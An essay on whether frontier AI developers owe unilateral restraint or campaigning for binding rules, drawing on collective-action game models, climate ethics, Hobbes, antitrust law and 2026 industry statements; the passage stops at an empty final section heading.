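# Do AI Developers Have a Duty to Support Binding Rules, or Only to Give Up Their Own Competitive Advantage?

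## The two duties and the race in which they arise

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for customers, staff and investment, and some of their leaders think this competition makes the technology more dangerous. A company that shares this worry can slow down by itself, for example by delaying its next model, and accept that rivals may overtake it. Or it can keep up with its rivals while campaigning for a law that would slow every company. It can also both slow down and campaign, or do neither. The ethical question is which of these actions an AI developer owes to other people, and under what conditions.

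In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave up some competitive advantage and gave some support to binding rules. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute. He committed Anthropic unilaterally to one measure, employee-like access for outside evaluators. He wrote that common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress would require the whole industry, with government support where coordination between companies raises legal problems. A delay in training followed at the end of November, as Lotz (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation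 based on five principles and presented Anthropic's own steps as a voluntary start on the same framework. A company might do all this from duty or because it suits its strategy, and we cannot tell which from its conduct alone.

### Restraint and support for rules

A *duty of restraint* is a duty to give up a competitive advantage, whether or not rivals do the same. A *duty to support rules* is a duty to use one's influence to bring about binding rules that apply to oneself and one's rivals. A rule is binding if a public authority can enforce it with penalties against every firm it covers. A promise that a firm makes about its own conduct, and can withdraw without legal penalty, is a *voluntary commitment*, even if many firms make it on the same day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) make clear in *AISN #83* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed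 in September 2026, is voluntary. A firm that signs such a document promises some restraint but has not yet supported a binding rule.

In political theory, Elizabeth Kahn (2023) defends a similar pair of duties. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* concerns harms that arise when many uncoordinated actions add up, such as climate change or excessive risk in financial markets. Kahn argues that individuals who face such a harm have "collectivization duties" to act with a view to creating governing bodies that can prevent it reliably, fairly and efficiently. She argues that they also have duties of restraint when serious harm is imminent and governance will arrive too late. Both are *pro tanto* duties, meaning that each has weight but stronger considerations can override it. Kahn's duty of restraint is narrower than the one defined above because it holds only where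 holding back could help to prevent the harm, so the claim that a firm must hold back whatever its rivals do needs a further argument.

A firm can support rules to three degrees. At minimum, it does *not obstruct* a rule, meaning that it does not lobby against it, fund its opponents or try to weaken it. A firm *backs* a rule when it uses its money, public testimony or standing with officials to support a proposal that others have made. It *initiates* a rule when it puts forward a proposal where there was none and tries to gather support for it, as Amodei did with his outline of legislation.

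A company can meet the demand not to obstruct by saying nothing, so someone who accepts only that demand accepts very little duty to campaign. But not obstructing can still have a significant effect. InfluenceMap's *Responsible Climate Lobbying* (2025), a guide from a group that tracks corporate lobbying, describes companies with ties to fossil fuels that use their influence to delay and weaken climate policy. When an industry is fighting a rule that already has public support, ending that opposition could help the rule more than an endorsement from another company would.

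### Two firms, Careful or Fast

An example shows why the two duties differ. Two firms develop competing AI systems, and each must choose to be Careful or Fast. If both are Careful, each earns 6. If both are Fast, each earns 4, because both have spent heavily and neither has gained on the other. If they choose differently, the Fast firm earns 8 and the Careful firm earns 2. The numbers are illustrative and cover only commercial gains. The table gives one firm's payoff for each combination.

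| | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is Careful** | 6 | 2 |
| **Firm is Fast** | 8 | 4 |

If the firm expects its rival to choose Careful, it earns 8 by choosing Fast and 6 by choosing Careful. If it expects its rival to choose Fast, it earns 4 by choosing Fast and 2 by choosing Careful. Fast is better by 2 in either case, so the firm doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both choose Fast and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had chosen Careful.

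This is a *collective action problem*, in which each party does best by acting one way, though all would do better if all acted another way. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem if it leaves safety below the level society would want and below the level the companies themselves would prefer. The example meets the condition about the companies, since both firms prefer 6 to 4.

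If a firm practises restraint alone, its payoff falls from 4 to 2, while the payoff of the rival it regards as reckless rises from 4 to 8.

A public authority could change these payoffs by fining any firm that goes Fast. With a fine of 3, Fast earns 5 against a Careful rival, where Careful earns 6, and 1 against a Fast rival, where Careful earns 2. Careful is now the better choice in both cases. Any fine above 2 has this effect, because a firm gains exactly 2 by going Fast. Both firms then choose Careful, earn 6 each, and pay no fine. The fine must be credible, and if the authority catches only half of all violations, it must exceed 4 to have the same effect. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik makes the same point about subway riders, who might not pay the fare without some threat of punishment, and notes that AI companies that pause voluntarily leave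 others free to continue.

Although the fine raises each firm's earnings from 4 to 6, a firm may still need a duty to support the binding rule, partly because campaigning for it costs money. The firm that pays for the campaign shares the benefit with a rival that paid nothing, so each may wait for the other to act. The campaign may also fail. Until it succeeds, the duty to support rules doesn't require the firm to stop going Fast, so a company can sincerely lobby for a speed limit and race in the meantime without contradicting itself. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it may do so.

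Suppose only one payoff changes, and both firms now earn 9 when both are Careful, perhaps because customers pay more for systems they trust. A firm with a Careful rival then earns 9 by being Careful and 8 by being Fast. A firm with a Fast rival still earns 4 by being Fast and 2 by being Careful. Each firm's best choice now depends on what the other does, and the two stable outcomes are both firms being Careful and both being Fast.

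In this version, a *conditional commitment*, a promise to hold back if named others do so too, can be enough. One firm announces that it will be Careful as long as its rival is. The rival can then be Careful and earn 9, or go Fast, prompting the first firm to do the same, and earn 4. Once both are Careful, neither gains by breaking its word. The same promise would have looked attractive in the original version, since 6 is better than 4, but each firm could then have gained 2 by cheating after the other had slowed down. The fine removes that temptation, and it doesn't arise at all when both firms earn 9 by being Careful.

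Each firm still needs confidence that its rival will be Careful. If a firm cannot observe its rival and thinks the rival will be Careful with probability *q*, then Careful is worth 9*q* + 2(1 − *q*) and Fast is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so Careful is better only when *q* is above two-thirds. A firm that privately wants mutual restraint, but is only 60% sure that its rival wants it too, will still race.

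The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) study this contrast in *Racing to Ruin*, using a fuller model in which two firms advance their technology until they choose to stop, and every advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. They find that when the risk is low relative to the profits from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, so the obstacle is coordination. In that case, if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a type that never stops, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. If firms learn too late that a rival has stopped, each may keep racing forever because the other does.

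Is the AI industry in the version with 6 or the version with 9? Fudenberg and Koh open with remarks from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed that this would be better. They read the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. The remarks are weaker evidence than that, because a firm in the original version also prefers a world in which everyone is Careful and could sincerely say the same thing. To tell the two versions apart, we would need to know whether a firm would stay Careful once its rivals had slowed and it could overtake them. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to reach, which at least suggests that he would not rely on promises.

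The payoffs so far cover only the two firms. But a collective action problem between companies can be good for the public, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out. Firms in a price war would all like it to end, while their customers benefit from the lower prices. So the moral case for ending a race has to come from harm to people outside the firms.

In this example, the race also creates a risk of disaster that everyone bears. The risk is 10% if both firms are Fast, 8% if only one is Careful, and 2% if both are Careful. One firm's restraint therefore lowers the risk by two percentage points, while a rule that slows both firms lowers it by eight, though the rule may never pass.

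The added risk also determines how much a firm must care about disaster before it chooses to be Careful. Suppose the original payoffs apply and a firm counts a disaster as a loss of *L*, in the same units as its earnings. Against a Careful rival, going Fast gains 2 and adds six percentage points of risk, so Careful is better once 0.06*L* exceeds 2, or *L* is above about 33. Against a Fast rival, going Fast gains 2 but adds only two points, so *L* must be above 100. The firm therefore always races if *L* is below 33, is Careful only if its rival is when *L* is between 33 and 100, and is always Careful above 100. In the middle range, the conditional promise can replace the fine. A firm that stood to lose only a single round of earnings, at most 8, would be far below the first threshold, but one that gave real weight to the public's losses might pass both.

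*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three-part pattern in a model where firms can speed up, slow down and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. An equilibrium in the model is a pattern of choices that neither firm gains by leaving. At low risk, the only equilibrium they find is racing. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also gave some weight to society's losses. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its internal progress for a time can build up a larger lead before its rival responds.

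It matters who bears the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in each of at least five rounds. Unsafe brings 1.5 units of progress, compared with 1.0 for Safe, and pays more in every round. A company's Unsafe choices put only its own accumulated winnings and prize at risk, not its rival's, so it has a prudent reason to slow down and may not need a moral one. In the Careful and Fast example, each firm's haste endangers people who have no say in it, and a firm would owe either duty to those people.

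### What each party owes when the group does not act

Philosophers had already discussed this structure in the ethics of climate change, where billions of people contribute to a harm that no one of them can stop. Elizabeth Cripps, in *Climate Change, Collective Responsibility and Individual Duties*, starts from smaller cases. In one, a child is drowning, and most of the holidaymakers on the beach would have to act together to save the child, but nobody has organised them. In another, hundreds of people crowd onto a bridge that can hold fifty, with children swimming underneath. Cripps assumes that the group ought to act and has not done so, then considers three kinds of duty that each member might have.

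*Mimicking* duties require a person to do what a fair collective scheme would assign her. Cutting one's own emissions is the standard example. *Promotional* duties require her to help create the scheme. *Direct* duties require her to protect the victims or reduce the harm, alone or with a few like-minded people. Cripps holds that promotional duties come first and direct duties supplement them.

An AI developer could mimic a sensible law by slowing to the pace it would set, even though no such law is in force. It could promote the law by campaigning for it. It could act directly by paying for defences against the misuse of AI, compensating people its systems have harmed, or agreeing with two or three willing rivals to go slower.

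The duty to support rules is plainly promotional. The duty of restraint is harder to classify, because the same delay can be mimicking, direct or promotional. A firm might delay a model because that would be its fair share under a scheme that does not exist (mimicking), because its own delay cuts the risk of disaster from 10% to 8% (direct), or so that legislators believe it when it says a slower pace is workable (promotional). Cripps thinks that mimicking actions, where they are appropriate at all, are generally ways of fulfilling the other two duties. *Individual Climate Justice Duties* (Cripps 2020), a later chapter, brings all three under the general aim of promoting collective progress. Someone who defends restraint for its own sake cannot accept that, since on Cripps's account the reason to hold back weakens whenever holding back stops being useful.

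Part of the disagreement concerns the type of duty involved. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, gives the usual division between *negative* duties not to harm others, which nobody disputes we have, and *positive* duties to give aid, whose extent and even existence philosophers dispute. Restraint looks like a negative duty because the firm stops adding to a danger, while campaigning for a law looks like a positive one because the firm helps to create something that would protect people. If this were the only consideration, a duty of restraint would be clearly easier to defend. Adriana Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, argues along these lines that a polluter's first duty is to stop taking part in the harm.

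The division is not clean, because not obstructing a rule is itself a form of restraint. Cripps also explains in the later chapter that philosophers have defended the collective duty to tackle climate change both as a positive duty to protect basic rights or vulnerable people and as a negative duty to act together to prevent the harm that our combined actions predictably cause. On the negative reading, a developer that campaigns for a rule is helping to end a harm it contributes to, so it cannot dismiss the campaign as charity.

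The duties also differ in how much they leave to the holder's judgement. Kant called duties such as beneficence *imperfect*. They require a person to adopt an end, such as the welfare of others, without fixing how much she must do for it or when. A duty to back or initiate rules leaves this kind of latitude, since a firm has to choose which bill to support, how much to spend and when to compromise. A duty not to obstruct leaves much less. A duty of restraint falls somewhere between, because it can be as definite as "do not release this model yet" or as open-ended as "develop more slowly".

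When a duty leaves room for choice, it is hard to check whether someone has met it, and a company could point to a single speech as proof that it had done its part. Cripps tries to make the promotional duty more specific. In her account, people should work out what an effective combined effort would look like, decide how to contribute given their skills, their influence and the sacrifices involved, correct for what other motivated people are likely to get wrong, and change course as the facts change. The duty does not require unreasonable sacrifice. This still leaves room for choice, but a firm with a large lobbying budget would struggle to argue that it could do the most good by giving one speech.

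### From individual polluters to AI firms

Cripps made her typology for individuals, and much of the climate literature is about how little any one individual can do. Stephanie Collins, in *Corporations' Duties in a Changing Climate*, illustrates this with a case where ten thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart shared among ten thousand thirsty men. A single pint adds one drop to each man's drink, and nobody can feel the difference. She estimates that a single flight does a few dollars' worth of expected harm. She argues that large corporations do not have this problem, because their actions make a significant difference. Even in climate change, the big producers are few. Hormio (2017), in *Can Corporations Have (Moral) Responsibility Regarding Climate Change Mitigation?*, cites an analysis that traces 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and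 2010 to 90 entities.

Even fewer actors are involved at the frontier of AI. The six signatories of the White House accord were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. With so few firms, the argument for campaigning because individual cuts are futile is much weaker, and two percentage points of disaster risk are far from negligible. Competition complicates this, because an AI developer that slows down may lose customers and investors to a rival that has not, whereas someone who gives up a flight does not usually give her neighbour a reason to fly more.

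The other large difference is political influence. Most citizens can vote, march and write letters. When the accord came out, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the industry's leaders at one table in the White House, under terms that amounted to self-policing. Cripps names the chief executive of a large listed company, along with the US president and the Pope, as someone more likely than most to bring about political change. Such a person can achieve more with the same personal sacrifice, and Cripps allows that corporate leaders may also owe more effort where their institutions bear a special liability for harm. Hormio adds that corporations that lobbied on climate change voluntarily widened their sphere of influence, and could be responsible for the damage their misinformation campaigns caused. By the same reasoning, an AI company that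 already lobbies can hardly claim that it has no responsibility for the content of the law.

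## The case for putting binding rules first

On one view, a firm with political influence should use it to work for a rule that binds everyone, but has no duty to slow down and fall behind its rivals before that rule exists. The philosopher Baylor Johnson defended this view for environmental problems in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003).

### Johnson's argument

Johnson uses Garrett Hardin's parable of herders who share a pasture. Each herder keeps all the meat, milk and wool from an animal she adds, while everyone shares the damage to the grass. Johnson puts her gain from adding an animal at 1 and her share of the damage at 1/X, where X is the number of animals on the pasture. Removing an animal reverses the two amounts, so with 500 animals on the pasture, she would lose the whole income from one and get back a five-hundredth of it in better grazing. Her neighbours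 could then put more of their own animals on the grass she had saved. This is a *tragedy of the commons*, in which independent users together ruin a resource that none of them would ruin alone.

Johnson's case about what a herder owes has seven steps:

1. No single user's share does any harm. Only the total does.
2. The only reason to cut back alone is therefore to help prevent the collapse.
3. Someone who cuts back alone has no reasonable expectation of preventing it, because too few others will follow without some assurance, and the rest can take what she leaves.
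4. Nobody has a duty to make a costly sacrifice that serves no purpose.
5. So nobody has a duty to cut back alone.
6. Everyone does have a duty to promote the common good, and a collective agreement doesn't face the obstacle that defeats lone restraint.
7. So everyone has a duty to work for such an agreement, and to keep to it once it is in effect.

Johnson mostly uses "agreement" to mean legislation or a treaty, with monitoring and sanctions for overuse. He therefore defends something close to a duty to support binding rules.

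The claim that agreements escape the obstacle needs defending, because organisers also give up time and money for a benefit that others share. Johnson admits that people will be tempted to leave the organising to someone else. But he points out that nobody can seize the results of a campaign the way a neighbour can graze the grass a careful herder has saved. The herders in Hardin's parable also communicate only by adding or removing animals, and a person who only cuts back limits herself in the same way. An organiser can warn the others, appeal to their interests, and propose ways to catch cheats. This doesn't guarantee success, and Johnson claims only that there is no systematic reason to expect failure.

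He thinks restraint is usually permissible and may be admirable, unless it ruins people who depend on the person making the sacrifice or becomes a substitute for organising. It can also help the campaign by testing whether a different way of living is workable and by convincing others that the campaigner is sincere. He writes that we cannot expect companies to adopt costly environmental plans voluntarily, because they may only undermine their own viability, but that firms deserve condemnation if they actively oppose rules that would "level the playing field".

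### Doing what everyone should do

Many people would reply that a herder should keep to a sustainable number of animals whatever the others do, because she would want everyone to do the same. This is the Kantian idea of *universalisability*, that a person should act only on principles she could will everyone to follow, and nobody could will that all the herders overgraze.

Johnson agrees that nobody can rationally universalise overuse, but he denies that this creates a duty to cut back alone. He distinguishes breaking a working agreement from declining to do alone what one wishes everybody would do. Someone who breaks the agreement benefits from other people's sacrifices while avoiding her own, which is a standard example of wrongdoing. Without an agreement, nobody has made sacrifices for her to exploit. Johnson still accepts the Kantian view that each person must do the right thing without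 waiting for the others, but he thinks the right thing is to start organising, and a duty to organise easily passes the Kantian test.

He then tests his view on harder cases. A murderer cannot excuse himself by saying that other murders will happen anyway, because each murder has its own victim. A poisoner who gives many small doses, each harmless alone, has no excuse either, because he controls the total dose.

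The case that troubles Johnson most has many people each throwing a pebble onto a pile that is slowly crushing an innocent person. No single pebble does the harm, and no single thrower can prevent it by stopping. Johnson looks for differences between this case and the pasture. One is how much a person would lose by refusing to throw. Someone who would lose nothing acts wrongly if she throws her pebble, while someone whom a dictator will imprison for refusing has some excuse. A mere reward for throwing excuses very little. The difference he relies on most is that people in the pebble case already have a collective agreement, the shared moral belief that one should not contribute to an innocent person's death. Herders do not yet have a comparable agreement about how much each may use when a pasture that used to be safe comes under strain.

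The argument also depends on restraint having no purpose except to avert the collapse, which Marion Hourdequin, who appeals to personal integrity, denies.

### Hobbes on performing alone

Thomas Hobbes reached a similar position in *Leviathan* (1651). He describes people with no government over them, each with reason to fear the rest. In chapter 14 he argues that everyone must seek peace as far as he can hope to obtain it, and must be willing to lay down the right to do as he likes when others are willing too. If the others refuse, he has no reason to give up his own right, since he would "expose himself to prey".

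In chapter 15 of Leviathan, Hobbes argues that moral laws always bind a person to want them to take effect, but bind him to act on them only when he has enough security that others will do the same. Someone who was modest and kept all his promises where nobody else did would ruin himself. But if he has that security and still breaks the rules, he is choosing war. Hobbes's remedy is a common power that can make people keep their agreements, which for AI developers would be a regulator that can impose penalties.

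However, Hobbes also argues that it is against reason to break a covenant after the other side has done its part. A developer whose rival had verifiably slowed down could not cite Hobbes to defend overtaking it.

His excuse for not going first also depends on the danger of death. A company that releases a model six months late risks losing revenue, staff and perhaps its independence. These losses are real but look more like the forgone reward in Johnson's pebble case than the dictator's prison. A firm that would go bankrupt has a better excuse than one that would fall to second place, but even a company's survival probably doesn't matter in the way a person's does.

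### Politics before personal cuts

In *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) considers someone who drives a fuel-hungry car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He examines a series of moral principles that might forbid the drive and concludes that none does. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming. He contrasts it with a case where five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and three would be enough. A sixth person who joins in is still a cause of the death because he intends the harm and his act is unusual, whereas the Sunday driver intends no harm and does something ordinary.

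Sinnott-Armstrong thinks governments have the main duty. If heavy traffic has made a bridge dangerous, the government ought to repair it, and its neglect does not give each driver a duty to fill in one crack. Individuals should get their governments to act. He ends by recommending that people enjoy their Sunday drives while working to make those drives illegal.

Cripps also ranks promotional duties above mimicking duties, on grounds of fairness, efficiency and effectiveness, but she does not claim that personal cuts are pointless. A person who mimics does her own share even though she knows that many others will not do theirs. Cripps thinks such a person could achieve more by persuading some of the others, or by doing more than her share where that would help. Some parts of a good scheme are also impossible to carry out alone, such as Cripps's example of a global fund for adapting to climate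 change. An AI equivalent would be an inspectorate that checks every developer's training runs.

Fairness is a reason for binding rules because, when only willing developers hold back, the unwilling carry less than their share of the burden, even if they are the most responsible for the problem. In the example of the Careful and Fast firms, when only Careful holds back, Fast is also rewarded despite being the reckless one.

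Cripps still sees a role for cutting back, partly as a signal. Drawing on work by Holly Lawford-Smith, she notes that a person's cuts may have to involve sacrifice before others will take them as a sign that the person would accept regulation. For a developer, that would mean a delay that loses customers is better evidence of its intentions than a delay it needed anyway to fix the product.

### From many herders to a few developers

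Johnson explicitly limits his argument to cases in which no user is large enough to do damage alone, and frontier AI may be an exception. If a company's model could by itself help someone build a biological weapon, Johnson's argument doesn't excuse the company, which can no more defend itself by pointing to its rivals than a murderer can by pointing to other murderers. It has to hold the model back whatever its rivals do.

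The argument fits better when the danger comes from the pace of the whole industry, for example because capabilities are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them. Each company adds to that pace but does not control it. Because there are so few developers, one company's restraint still does some good, but each company still has an incentive to move too fast. Even if six equal firms bore all the harm from a disaster, each would bear only a sixth of the harm caused by its own haste, and in fact most of the harm would fall on people outside the industry.

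When a developer slows down, its rivals can take the customers and engineers it leaves, much as other herders can use the grass that a careful herder leaves. Johnson concedes that cuts in carbon emissions have no such effect. Although the rivals gain market share, they do not necessarily undo all the safety that the delay achieved.

The pebble case creates more trouble for developers. Johnson excuses the herder mainly because no shared norm yet covers her conduct, whereas a norm against contributing to innocent deaths already covers the pebble thrower. That norm also seems to cover a developer that believes the race is raising the chance of mass death. The developer could answer that people accept many activities that put others at some risk, including driving, and have not agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable. This answer is fair when the added risk is small, but it would be very hard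 to accept if one firm's haste adds two percentage points, as in the two-firm example. Sinnott-Armstrong's test also gives developers little help, because training a frontier model is a very unusual act.

The small number of leading American AI companies does strengthen the other half of Johnson's view, the duty to organise. A herder among hundreds might struggle to reach the others, but the heads of these companies can call each other, and officials will take their calls.

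It is less certain that an agreement would work. Johnson expects an effective one to include monitoring and sanctions, but a training run is easier to hide than a herder's flock. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a coordinated slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control and expresses doubt that the race can slow. If that is right, coordination also faces a systematic obstacle, at least between countries. A national law covering firms with known offices and data centres is a more modest aim, but it would not bind foreign rivals.

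Cripps's comparative case for putting binding rules first suits AI better than Johnson's does. A firm can accept that its own restraint would do some good and still argue that a rule would do much more, as in the two-firm example.

### The argument as developers make it

AI companies have made the comparative argument themselves. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, discussed AI systems that could design their own successors. Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing the technology would probably be good if it could be done effectively. They argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. They also wrote that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic,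 they added, expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

This commitment is conditional, and its conditions are demanding. Several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who decides disputes. Favaro and Clark say that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but note that such regimes took decades to build. A company could therefore leave its promise unfulfilled for years through no fault of its own. The promise's value depends on what the company does to bring the conditions about,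 and the essay promises research and meetings for that purpose.

The argument about who leads also depends on who is second. If the next company is about as careful as the first, a pause by the leader does the public little harm and gains some time. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose objection Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, suggested that the company with the best model could refrain from using it for frontier research while everyone else had access to it. Howard opposes slowing down, but he thought a company should do this if it meant what it said. He thought the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That doesn't seem to follow, since a rival could use the model to build a better one. But he has identified a form of restraint that only the leader can practise, and the objection that a pause would merely change the leader does not address it.

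OpenAI's leaders put forward a different proposal in November. First, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for limits across the industry, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president, followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted evolving limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans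 in Control*, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

The statement about never building superintelligence is a duty of restraint in form, because it does not depend on what rivals do. The limits are a call for coordination. The two principles name no authority to enforce them, so they fall short of a binding rule unless legislation follows. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsher than the text warrants, but a threshold that can move, with no stated procedure for moving it, leaves a great deal to the companies. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for more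 formal arrangements, in the form of shared national and international standards with the United States in the lead.

### Why firms may be unable to agree among themselves

American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to slow down together by private contract, without legislation. Nicholas Felstead (2026) explains the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a legal analysis published by Lawfare. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification, and an agreement to limit output is one of the clearest examples. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

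The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies bind themselves by contract, a court could find the contract illegal per se. A version in which each company contracts separately with a common auditor is easier to defend, but one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's products. The features that would make companies stick to a pause, such as commitments, notification and consequences for cheating, would also prove an agreement in court.

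Good motives may not protect a company from antitrust liability. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead allows that a court might treat catastrophic risk differently. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

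On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs allege that the companies formed an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The plaintiffs would therefore leave developers free to support binding rules and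 to give up their own competitive advantage, and would forbid only the private agreement that might have replaced a law.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The antitrust problem therefore strengthens the case for legislation, because it removes or at least weakens the main alternative, voluntary agreement among the developers themselves.

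Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow down together. An exemption would permit an agreement without requiring anyone to join it or keep to it. It would therefore be enough only if neither firm could gain by cheating once the other had slowed, as in the version of the two-firm example where both earn 9 by being Careful.

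Lawyers disagree about how serious the obstacle is. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many preferred guidance from the enforcement agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the best policy was to regulate AI in advance, which Johnson's argument would also support. Guidance could make it safer to share test results or develop common standards, but firms that want to agree on a slower pace have a much stronger reason to ask for a law.

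### Racing while campaigning

An AI company could accept all of this and still build more powerful models as fast as it can while lobbying Washington for binding rules. Sinnott-Armstrong recommends much the same to his Sunday driver, who may keep driving while working to change the law. This is harmless for the driver, and may not even be inconsistent, but a developer that did the same could add to a danger for years while citing a law that may never pass.

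The best reply on Johnson's behalf is that his view requires much more than hiring a lobbyist. Someone has to initiate an agreement, which he says takes time, effort and sometimes risk. The organiser has to inform the others, find a workable form of regulation, and look for ways to enforce it on the reluctant. A company that did this seriously would be asking for a rule that cost it money, and it could not fund the rule's opponents in the meantime. It would also keep all its ordinary duties, including the duty not to release a model that is dangerous by itself. Johnson accepts that the case for lone restraint grows stronger as the sacrifice involved gets smaller, so a company can't use his argument to skip precautions that require little sacrifice.

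Once an effective scheme exists, the company must keep to it, even if it suspects that some rivals are cheating and even if it could cheat undetected. The White House accord of September 2026 shows that it can be hard to tell when this duty begins. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes a voluntary but "morally binding" document with internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Johnson thinks an effective agreement needs rules, monitoring, sanctions and a way to amend it, though he accepts that it may be customary rather than formal. The accord has some of these features but no legal penalties. A signatory could reasonably say that no scheme yet governs the pace of the race, but that would be a weak excuse for avoiding the audits it had promised.

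Johnson also answers the suggestion that campaigning for rules discourages restraint. A firm that expects a law has a commercial reason to prepare early, because it will have an advantage when the law takes effect. If other firms then defeat the law, those that prepared have spent money for nothing. Voluntary restraint can therefore become cheaper when firms support rules, and it becomes more expensive when they oppose them.

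The reply is still incomplete. Johnson calls the duty to organise an imperfect duty, and he doesn't say when a failed campaign should be replaced by something else. Kahn's duty of restraint, which applies where governance would come too late, amends the argument here. Johnson also suspected that people prefer personal sacrifices because they are comfortable, since each person decides how much to give and nobody badgers her for more. An AI company has the opposite temptation, to campaign rather than slow down, because campaigning costs a small part of its budget while slowing down could lose it the lead.

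In the two-firm example, racing during a campaign is better for the public only if it makes the law sufficiently more likely to pass. The assumed risk of disaster is 2% if the law passes. If it fails, the risk is 10% if the campaigning firm has raced and 8% if it has held back. The expected risk is therefore 10 − 8*r* percent if the firm races and 8 − 6*h* percent if it holds back, where *r* and *h* are the chances that the law passes in each case. If the two chances are equal, holding back is at least as good. Racing is better only if *r* is greater than 0.25 + 0.75*h*. For example, if the law would have a 20% chance of passing when the firm holds back, racing would have to raise that chance above 40%.

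Leading the field may give a developer more influence over legislation, since legislators may listen more closely to the company with the best model. Amodei similarly claims that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' safety practices, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up AI development. A developer that races to gain influence needs that gain to be large to justify racing, and it should be able to name the laws it has used its influence to support.

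## The case for holding back whatever rivals do

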